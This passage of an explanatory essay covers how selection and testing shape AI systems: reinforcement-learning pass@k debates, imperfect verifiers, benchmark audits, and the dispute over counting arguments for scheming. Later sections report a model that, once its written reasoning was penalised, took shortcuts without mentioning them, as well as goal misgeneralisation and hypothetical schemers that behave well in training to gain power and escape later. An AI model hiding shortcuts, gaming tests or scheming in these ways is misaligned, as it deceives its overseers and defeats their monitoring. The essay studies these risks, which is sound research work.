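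On school mathematics, an average of 20% of the selected changes succeeded. The share was 87% for Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3.5-9B, but at most 3% for ten other models. It was 12% for a model with 27 billion parameters, so it did not simply rise with size. These results do not directly contradict Gan and Isola's finding about density, because a model that already scores well has less room to gain ten points.

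Gröger and colleagues also tried nine other behaviours, such as answering in French, copying the input or applying a letter cipher. Only 1.3% of the selected changes succeeded. Selecting changes using 32 items is crude, and a search with more candidates and practice questions might do better. Still, single random changes that reliably add a skill seem to be common only for some models and tasks.

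### Reinforcement learning and the base model's abilities

Reinforcement learning also selects from what a trained model already produces. With *verifiable rewards*, a program checks the model's answers to decide which attempts succeeded. Researchers disagree about whether this training lets a model solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems that the *base model*, the model before reinforcement learning, could already solve.

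Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, addressed this with *pass@k*, the share of problems solved within *k* attempts, which Brown and colleagues also measured. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves the problem within *k* attempts with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

Models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead after 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% with one attempt, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

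Training can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering its pass@256, the chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training raises the first figure to 90% but lowers the second to zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

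Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read a base model's solutions to the 25 hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one solution with valid reasoning for 24 of them. The pattern also held for programming, where guessing is very unlikely to pass all the tests. On one competition set, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model solved. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Training a model to imitate a stronger one did extend what it could solve.

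One reply, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), counts an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that standard, reinforcement learning improved results however many attempts the model was allowed.

A stronger reply is that a falling pass@256 can hide real gains. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that training typically uses about eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the model's pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%. More training on the problem can't raise pass@256 much, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower pass@256 on other problems. In the paper's experiment, continuing from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training data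 raised single-attempt accuracy only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues also tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during ordinary training, although a larger number of other problems stopped being solvable. The newly solvable problems are evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning adds nothing, at least if failing 256 attempts means that a model can't solve a problem.

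That definition is somewhat arbitrary. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even choosing tokens at random would produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. Suppose a problem takes five steps and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 3 million attempts. If training on easier problems raises the figure for each step to 50%, it will succeed about once in 32 attempts. The solution is then new in practice, even though the base model could already produce each step.

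The model's starting point also seems to matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it began directly from a model still in pretraining. The paper suggests that gains at higher *k* disappear when a model has already been trained on worked solutions to the same questions. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes the question as still debated. It finds that long training on difficult problems can make a model lose the ability to solve easier ones, and argues that such training can expand a model's abilities in areas where the base model is weak.

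### When every attempt fails

A model that never succeeds gives reinforcement learning nothing to reinforce. GRPO, for example, compares each attempt with the others on the same problem. If an attempt earns a reward *r* of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its *advantage* is

*A* = (*r* − *r̄*) / σᵣ,

where *r̄* is the average reward in the group and σᵣ is the standard deviation. A tiny constant added to σᵣ prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on training, as Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in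 LLMs*, explain.

If a model solves a problem once in 100 attempts on average, eight attempts will all fail 92% of the time. At one success in a million, training would almost never include a success. The hidden-string puzzle has the same difficulty when the score is only "right" or "wrong".

Some versions of reinforcement learning penalise wrong answers even when every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues used a reward of −1 for failure and trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts. Pass@256 on difficult benchmarks then rose above the base model's. Penalties make the sampled mistakes less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else, but they don't indicate which alternative is right. The model could probably solve many of these problems occasionally.

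Cai and colleagues instead trained models on a teacher's solutions before applying reinforcement learning. They did this in three rounds, each time using worked solutions to 20 problems at or just beyond the limit of the model's ability. Pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Training on the teacher's solutions enabled the models to solve some problems often enough for the rewards to take effect.

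### What earlier training contributes

Pretraining makes successful changes common enough for these methods to work. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to networks with no pretraining, accuracy stayed near zero at every size they tried. RandOpt also failed to improve a version of GPT-2 with about 0.1 billion parameters.

Gröger and colleagues measured how much of an adapted model's ability was present before adaptation. For each layer, they trained a *shift*, a fixed list of numbers added to the network's internal values. Each shift is the same for every question, so only the original model can distinguish one question from another. Across 17 tasks and 18 models, shifts raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, about the same as the 74.5% from LoRA, a method with far more adjustable numbers.

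They then applied shifts to versions of one model saved at different points in pretraining. In the version saved after 9 billion tokens, a shift raised accuracy at sorting texts into categories from 57% to 86%. On science questions and several other kinds of task, the adapted model did no better than always giving the most common answer until pretraining had reached about 105 billion tokens.

Some skills were missing even from fully pretrained models. One task was to count the vowels in a list of made-up words and give the remainder when that count is divided by three. Gröger and colleagues could not read the answer from the original models' internal values, and accuracy with shifts stayed close to the 33% expected from guessing. The largest LoRA they tried on this task reached 52% and 55% on two models, so training with gradients could add some ability that the shifts could not.

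RandOpt's success is weak evidence of how rare good language models are among all possible parameter settings, because gradient descent had already found the region that RandOpt searches. Gan and Isola also saw the gains level off as they made more guesses. They suggest that much larger improvements may require moving further from the trained model, where good settings may again be too rare to find by guessing.

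## Where systems that pass their tests still fail

If a test is imperfect, a program that passes it is less likely to be correct when correct programs are rare. Suppose 1% of candidate programs are correct, every correct one passes, and 2% of the faulty ones pass too. Out of a million candidates, 10,000 correct and 19,800 faulty programs pass, so about 34% of the passing programs are correct. If only 0.01% of candidates are correct, 100 correct and 19,998 faulty programs pass the same test, and the share falls to about 0.5%.

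In general, if a share *c* of the candidates is correct and a share *f* of the faulty ones passes, the share of passing candidates that are correct is

*c* / (*c* + (1 − *c*)*f*).

This is close to 1 only if *f* is much smaller than *c*. If 0.01% of candidates are correct, the test must pass no more than about one in a million faulty programs for 99% of the passing programs to be correct. Adding a second test that also passes 2% of faulty programs would raise the share from 0.5% to 20% if the two tests' mistakes were independent. But a faulty program that passes one test often has a subtle error that a similar test is also likely to miss.

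The formula also explains why training matters even when developers filter the results. Training makes correct candidates more common, so a candidate that passes a test is more likely to be correct if it came from a trained model than if it was random code that passed the same test.

### Trying again until something passes

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, applied this reasoning to language models that keep generating programs until one passes a checker, which they call a *verifier*. More attempts can only help if the verifier is perfect, but a model that keeps trying a problem it cannot solve will eventually produce a faulty program that an imperfect verifier passes.

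Suppose a model writes programs to solve 100 problems. For 50 of them, half of its programs are correct, and for the other 50, none are. A verifier passes every correct program and 2% of incorrect ones, and the model submits the first program that passes.

| Attempts allowed per problem | Correct submissions | Faulty submissions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 1.5 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 47.6 | 5.8 | 41.9 |
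| 10 | 49.0 | 10.1 | 38.9 |
| 100 | 49.0 | 44.3 | 4.7 |
| No limit | 49.0 | 51.0 | −2.0 |

After about ten attempts, almost all the submissions added by extra computing are faulty. If a faulty submission does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit here is five attempts.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan found the same pattern on two collections of short programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used a much larger set of tests to find the false positives, which were accepted programs that were faulty. Models that were less accurate on a single attempt also produced more false positives, so a weak model could not match the single-attempt accuracy of a sufficiently strong one, however many attempts it made. When they counted a false positive as worse than no answer, the best number of attempts was sometimes below ten.

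Better tests raise this ceiling, and an exact proof checker removes it. Brown and colleagues counted a software issue as solved if any of 250 attempts passed its tests, so some of the 56% they reported as solved may be false positives.

### Tests that score wrongly

The guarantees based on counting candidates assume that the scoring is correct. Audits of two widely used programming benchmarks found that the scoring was often wrong.

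SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a bug or missing feature and the code from before programmers addressed it. The model then changes the code and passes if the result satisfies hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

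The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required details the solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", a name that was not in the problem description, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the description. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests covered three.

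These flaws mostly make models look worse than they are. The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited problems that o3 had trouble with. But even if every unaudited problem is sound, the 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the full 500. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

Tests that reject correct work can also favor a model that has memorized the answer over an equally skilled one that hasn't. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions. In one of them, the tests required a new setting called "edit_only" that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included information about that setting from the project's later history. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could all reproduce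 parts of the original solutions or problem texts, which shows that they had been trained on some of them.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. Leading models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after an audit of those tasks. Human engineers judged 34.1% of them broken, compared with 27.4% in a review assisted by AI agents.

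This time the auditors also reported tests that let incomplete work pass. Human reviewers judged this to be the main flaw in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. The true share may be higher, because tasks that accept incomplete work produce fewer of the puzzling failures that draw auditors' attention.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

A test can correctly check what it covers and still leave out much of what users need. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured this by asking *maintainers*, who decide which changes a software project accepts, to review code written for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 changes by five AI models, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each change.

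The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted. They approved only 68%, so their decisions were partly a matter of taste. METR allowed for this by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%. Even after this adjustment, approval rates averaged 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and about half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been good enough to accept.

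Some of the rejected changes were only untidy or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the problem, which makes them false positives in the strict sense. In METR's comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the maintainers also found more cases in which its passing code did not work properly. From Claude 4 Opus to Claude 4.5 Sonnet, most of the improvement was in code quality.

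METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The comparison also includes no model newer than 2025.

METR's reviewers found that the tests had rejected a valid change in only one of 27 issues. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, probably because OpenAI looked for flaws in problems that a fairly strong model kept failing, and flawed problems are overrepresented in that group.

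Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, designed a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. More than 20 open-source developers spent over 40 hours on each task, writing criteria for code they would accept into their own projects. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, the benchmark's first version had an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro.

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the current version, which has larger tasks and stricter criteria. A solution that misses any essential requirement scores zero, and other solutions receive a weighted score. Some criteria cover things a careful programmer would infer without being told. For example, if the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in parallel code, a thorough solution fixes both.

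| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The gap between the first and last models in this table grew from 10.4 points to 27.8. Models with similar scores on the easier version therefore differed a good deal when the tasks were larger and the criteria covered more of the job, though the figures don't show how much each change contributed. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the best in the company's comparison.

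Small gaps between the leaders may be due to chance. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* uses 132 tasks in its own version of the benchmark, so a score near 50% can have a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way at 95% confidence. Comparing models on the same tasks reduces the uncertainty, but how much depends on how similar their mistakes are.

Human approval is also an imperfect test. While checking its tasks, Cognition found a security flaw in code that one project had already accepted. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project originally adopted.

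### Being right once and being right every time

Most benchmarks report an average score, which does not show whether a model can answer the same question correctly every time. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues at Google (2026) studied the difference between average performance and this kind of consistency. They used 544 questions that are easy for people, built from questions that some model had already answered wrongly.

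The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then counted a question as solved only if the model answered correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the question. By that standard, the same five models averaged 86%.

If each model always got the same questions wrong and the rest right, the two figures would have been equal. The drop means that the models made occasional mistakes on many more questions than a single try revealed. A leading model failed at least once on about one question in seven.

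Occasional mistakes matter more in longer work. If a job has 100 steps, each step succeeds 97% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result, the whole job succeeds about 5% of the time. Systems that notice and correct their mistakes can succeed much more often.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide the worst. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with questions about text.

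### Work outside benchmarks

Real work often has no automatic test. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to find the relevant background and use the same sorts of tools as employees, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to human work. In October 2026, the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65% of the available marks.

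Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores can rise faster than usefulness. Benchmark designers often base the difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people do, and they prefer tasks that are easy to grade. Developers may also train models specifically to do well on the benchmarks.

Hong repeated the exercise in November with six models (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). None met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two models are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A manager therefore could not have told from their benchmark results which was better at this work.

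The failures mostly involved judgement. In research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a model checking its own work would have missed some of these faults. Two Claude models did analyse a data centre as well as a contractor.

These results come from one organisation, which chose the tasks and graded them. A score of 82% against an employee's standard is still quite useful, since a person can often finish work that is mostly done. How much time that saves depends on how easily the person can find the missing part.

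### What happens when selection uses the score

The gap between a test and its purpose can grow when developers select models by their scores. Suppose each candidate's score is its real quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one unit. If developers keep the best scorer of 1,000 candidates, its score will be about 4.6 units above average, but only half of that lead, about 2.3 units, will be real quality. With an error-free test, they would choose a candidate whose quality is about 3.2 units above average.

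Scoring the top system again on new items corrects for luck, but not for a scoring method that always gives extra marks for something useless, such as longer answers. Choosing systems by score still improves quality in this example, but it also favours anything else that raises the score.

Training selects repeatedly, making behaviour that scores well more likely at each step. Suppose a model attempts a hard task 100 times. It does the work properly 10 times, takes a shortcut and mentions it in its written reasoning 60 times, and takes a shortcut without mentioning it 30 times. Developers then penalise every shortcut that the reasoning mentions. If this eliminated the 60 mentioned shortcuts and left the other two behaviours in their original proportion, 25% of later attempts would be proper work and 75% would be unmentioned shortcuts. The arithmetic is the same as for false positives, because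 the unmentioned shortcuts are faulty candidates that pass.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

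The penalty had made the reasoning a worse guide to what the model did. Anyone who looked only at the reasoning would have wrongly thought that the problem had shrunk by more than half. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write while reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning to find problems, but it is more informative if training does not reward the model for making it look good.

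Training can explain the change without any intention to deceive. It made penalized text less likely, and the model could avoid the penalty as effectively by not mentioning the shortcut as by not taking it. The figures alone do not show whether the model also represented the omission as a way to avoid detection.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) documented a related problem, in which models score equally well on the usual test but behave differently under new conditions. The paper calls a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return any of these models and the test gives no reason to prefer one.

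They introduce the idea with a standard model of epidemics. If each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for *D* days on average, the number of infected people initially grows at a rate of

β − 1/*D*.

An epidemic with β = 0.3 and *D* = 10 grows at a rate of 0.2 per day, and so does one with β = 0.7 and *D* = 2. A forecaster cannot distinguish them from early case counts, but in this model the first eventually infects about 94% of the population and the second about 51%. A forecaster who fits the early data perfectly may therefore be badly wrong about the total, and needs other evidence, such as how long patients remain infectious.

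D'Amour and colleagues then trained groups of neural networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set details such as the starting values and the order of the examples. Image classifiers with almost identical accuracy on ordinary test photographs differed much more on degraded photographs, such as ones made coarser. Networks trained to detect eye disease caused by diabetes did about equally well on images from familiar types of camera, but their accuracy varied more on images from a type that was absent from training.

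A hospital that picked one of these networks by its test score would in effect be choosing its performance on the new camera at random, though only among networks that training had already made good at the task. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing the particular conditions that matter in use, which for the hospital means testing on images from the new camera.

The networks in these experiments are old, and larger models trained on more varied data may differ less from one seed to the next. But more data helps only if it distinguishes between the candidates. For example, a million more reports from the first days of the two epidemics would not make their totals any less uncertain.

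### How these failures differ from those of random programs

A typical random program fails a good test outright, rather than passing it and then failing on an unusual case. Most of the long random programs in Langdon's proof ignore their input, so they would fail almost any test with varied answers. By contrast, the models METR studied often fixed the reported bug but broke a project's conventions, and the leading models on *Humanity's First Exam* got nearly every question right at least once.

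Their failures also cluster around things people can identify, such as an unstated requirement, a visual detail or a camera that was missing from the training data. In each case, the test did not measure something users needed. Counting all possible programs would not have predicted where these failures occurred, and it cannot estimate how common they will be. Testing the system under the conditions of its intended use, with criteria that cover the whole job, gives better estimates.

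## The dispute over whether the argument applies to an AI's goals

In this dispute, a *goal* is an outcome that a system works towards in many situations, changing its methods to suit each one. Testing a network on images from a new camera can expose a failure that the original test missed. An unintended goal can be harder to detect, because systems with different goals may behave identically throughout training and testing.

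In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. Going for the coin therefore earned the same reward as going to the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the network still headed right. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its developers did not intend.

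Moving the coin revealed the error because the network played the same way whether or not anyone was testing it. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well during it, whatever its goal was.

### Carlsmith's counting argument

Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, examines this possibility. A model is *scheming* if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins during an *episode*, roughly one round of practice. A model that wants gold coins will score well, and so will a model that wants the reward itself. But a model that wants as many paperclips as possible over all of time could also score well, if it understands that it is in training and expects good behaviour now to give it more power later. The same is true of a model that wants staples. The argument then runs:

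1. Models that are not schemers need fairly specific goals to score well.
2. Schemers can score well with a very wide range of goals.
3. So there are more high-scoring schemers than high-scoring models of other kinds.
4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

The argument about an AI's goals accepts that training finds models that score well, unlike the argument that random programs fail. It concerns which of the high-scoring models training finds. More tests of the same kind would not help. If every schemer passes, *f* is 1 in the formula for false positives, and the share of sound candidates among those that pass stays at *c*, its value before the test.

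Carlsmith calls this the strict counting argument and does not rely on it, because its last step assumes that training is equally likely to produce each model. In a city with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, someone who prefers Mexican food may still choose it. Similarly, training may be more likely to produce one class of models than another, regardless of how many models each class contains.

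Even a very large ratio of schemer-like goals to other goals may matter little. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and that each step of gradient descent can rule out half of the remaining goals. A hundred steps could then cancel the schemers' advantage, and large training runs have far more steps than that. But a step can reduce that advantage only if it somehow distinguishes schemers from other models. If both give identical outputs on every training example, their loss is the same, and any preference for one over the other has to come from the way training works.

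Carlsmith does find a "hazy counting argument" persuasive. He reasons that a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to think that training avoids schemers. He calls this reasoning "unprincipled and informal". He puts the probability of scheming at about 25%, but only for a model that is somewhat better than humans, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on long, realistic tasks.

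He also gives reasons why the probability might be lower. Training may keep changing a model's goal even while the model behaves well, in which case scheming would not protect the goal. Schemers must also do extra reasoning, such as checking for chances to escape, which may lower their scores. Before a model understands that it is in training, a schemer-like goal that lowers its reward will be at a disadvantage.

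Two of Carlsmith's other arguments follow the course of training instead of comparing finished models. In one, a model acquires an ambitious, unintended goal by accident, later comes to understand its situation, and begins to scheme. In the other, a model already understands its situation but has a goal that does not earn full reward, and the smallest change that would raise its score might turn it into a schemer. The number of schemer-like goals matters here too, because the more there are, the more likely it is that one is close to the model's current goal. However, an objection to the strict argument doesn't refute either of these arguments.

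### Yudkowsky and Soares on unintended goals

According to the LessWrong post *IABIED Book Review* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction.

They start from the fact that training rewards a system's behaviour whatever its motive, so any motive that produces good behaviour in training will do. Their main example is evolution. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but humans ended up with preferences that would have been hard to predict, such as a taste for ice cream. A more powerful AI will have options it never had in training, including new ways to satisfy its preferences that its developers would hate. If it can also resist correction, the developers won't get a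 second attempt.

None of those steps requires counting goals. They describe how training could produce the wrong goal and why the mistake might stay hidden until it was too late. But Yudkowsky and Soares also claim in the book that an AI's preferences are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own", and the mechanism alone does not establish that probability. To support it, they add the counting argument that many possible goals would make an AI act friendly, and that most of these would lead to disaster if a powerful AI pursued them wholeheartedly. They would not need this argument if they knew how often gradient descent produces harmful goals, but they cannot learn that from evolution, which is a single case of a different process.

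Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that evolution is a misleading analogy for AI training. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with the brain and none of what an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent changes every parameter directly, so it is more like human learning, which can instill values. For example, a child who grows up where everyone considers lending at interest immoral will very likely come to agree.

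Direct access to the parameters is a real difference, but it does not let gradient descent distinguish between two goals that fit the training examples equally well. Gradient descent changed every parameter of the CoinRun network, and the network still learned the wrong goal.

Barnett and colleagues compare the claim about friendly behaviour to suspecting a colleague who brings in home-made cookies. Many motives could explain the cookies, including a plot to poison everyone, but nobody concludes that the colleague is probably a murderer. The example works because we know a lot about colleagues and very little about poisoners among them. It shows that listing possible motives doesn't establish how likely they are, but it doesn't help us estimate the probability for a new kind of system, about which we know less.

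They also doubt that developers will get only one attempt. AI systems will probably pass through many stages between harmless and unstoppable, and developers can correct problems at each one, as they have with successive language models. Such corrections would help a great deal with failures that appear early, but less with a system that behaved well until it could no longer be stopped.

### The parody about memorising

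In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope parody the strict argument by copying it step by step. In the parody, a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, but one that memorises its training data can do anything on other inputs. Memorisers are therefore far more numerous, so training should find one.

One example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of these numbers and 19,999 possible sums. About 10 to the power 430,096,561 functions fit the 992 worked examples used to train the network. If each function were equally likely, the chance of getting more than half of the remaining sums right would be roughly 1 in 10 to the power 185 million. Yet networks trained on those examples do generalise to new sums.

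Memorising networks do exist, and Belrose and Pope describe an experiment that deliberately trained networks to do badly on new images while fitting the training images almost perfectly. These networks got less than 53% of new images right, where guessing would get 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad networks were nearby in the space of parameter settings.

The parody shows that training isn't more likely to produce a class of functions just because that class is larger. It doesn't show that training avoids schemers, because a process that avoids one large class of functions may still favour another.

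### Equal probability for each possibility

Belrose and Pope trace both arguments to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for dice because people make dice to land on each face equally often. It fails for the angle at which a die comes to rest, since dice almost never stop on a corner. If we divide the possibilities into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the rule gives any event a probability of 50%.

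Bertrand's paradox raises the same difficulty, because the probability that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how the chord is chosen. A LessWrong author applied the paradox to AI in 2026, arguing that a system's goal, like the chord's midpoint, is one feature of something more complicated, and that spreading probability evenly over that feature has no special justification.

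Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference by applying it only to whatever is most fundamental in an explanation. If an AI had a "goal slot" whose contents directed the rest of the system, one could treat all goals as equally likely without assuming the same of all behaviours. Belrose and Pope reply that training is unlikely to produce such a slot, because machinery that could serve any goal is wasteful when a system needs to do only certain things. In their view, a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and a "goal" is just our summary of them.

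One argument is that intense selection for a score inside a system need not make the whole system pursue that score by every possible means. In a hypothetical hospital system, a language model proposes surgical plans and a second model picks the one least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. With an enormous number of plans to choose from, the system might pick one in which staff clean the operating theatre forever and never operate, but it would have no reason to pick one that involves blackmailing the management.

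The example fits a system that chooses from a list of surgical plans better than one that makes its own long-term plans. Carlsmith answered that explicit goals do explain some behaviour, such as his buying a flight to New York because he wants to go there. A system trained on long tasks might have goals in that sense without having a separate part that stores them.

Belrose and Pope also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots. They argue that selection need not settle which, so long as the frog behaves well in every situation it is likely to meet. The difference doesn't matter in a pond where the black dots are flies, but it determines whether the frog eats after a move to a tank full of black beads. Worries about goal misgeneralisation are about changes of this kind.

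### What the failure of the parody says about schemers

Carlsmith replied that the parody is weak evidence about scheming. Suppose a town has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one, and all we know about Bob is that he ate out on Saturday. It would be odd to feel confident that he did not eat Chinese food. Then we learn that he played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled us about his leisure, but that gives us little reason to ignore the number of restaurants when we guess what he ate.

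The two questions about networks are related, since both concern how a network extends what it learned to new cases. Carlsmith accepts that a connection is possible but wants it spelled out, which would require naming a property that training favors and showing that schemers lack it. Consistent behavior on old and new cases would not qualify, because a schemer may pursue the same goal in both. Simplicity might qualify, but it is not obvious that schemers are less simple than other models.

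One such property that Belrose and Pope suggest is that networks favour functions whose output changes little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer has to switch behaviour on a subtle cue. But language models already respond sharply to small changes in input, as AlphaCode did when Li and colleagues rewrote problems to ask for the opposite. A general preference for smoothness therefore does not rule out such a switch.

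Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Carlsmith's estimate of 25% is not directly comparable because it assumes a model that already pursues goals and understands its situation.

### Counting programs instead of functions

In the comments on the essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger objected that the parody counts functions when it should count the programs or parameter settings that compute them. Simple functions have more of these programs and settings.

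Suppose a program has 1,000 bits of space. If a rule for drawing a straight line takes 100 bits, the other 900 never run and can hold anything, so 2⁹⁰⁰ programs draw the line. If storing the data points takes 600 bits, the other 400 determine the output everywhere else, so 2⁴⁰⁰ programs memorise the data. The programs that draw the line outnumber those that memorise by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰, although they all compute the same function. Counted this way, most programs that fit the data generalise, which agrees with the simplicity bias of random networks.

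Hubinger's objection therefore defends counting against the parody, but whether it supports the argument for scheming depends on how simple schemers are. Steven Byrnes, another commenter, regards counting and simplicity as two ways of making the same argument. The instruction "the goal is", with the rest left to whatever happens to be in memory, is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness". The space that a specific goal would have used can then hold any other goal.

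One can put this in symbols. Let *g* be the number of bits needed to specify the intended goal, and *k* the number of extra bits needed to make a model scheme. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, then

schemers / non-schemers ≈ 2^(*g* − *k*).

Schemers are about a million times as common if *g* is 50 and *k* is 30, and about a million times as rare if the values are swapped. The result depends entirely on *g* and *k*, which nobody has measured.

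There are reasons to think both are fairly small. Carlsmith points out that schemers and other models both need detailed representations of things like honesty and human values, if only to behave well in training. The schemer saves only the bits needed to point to one of these as its goal, and pointing to one concept among a million takes about 20 bits. Byrnes's argument reduces *k*, because anyone discussing a very capable AI has already assumed that it can plan and deceive, so the abilities themselves don't count as extra bits.

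Counting bits also leaves out how long a program takes to run. A schemer has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story, and Carlsmith guesses that this extra computation outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Byrnes thinks the extra computation is real but may be tiny. Whether it matters probably depends on how scarce computing is during training, which developers can partly control, for example by putting a model under more time pressure.

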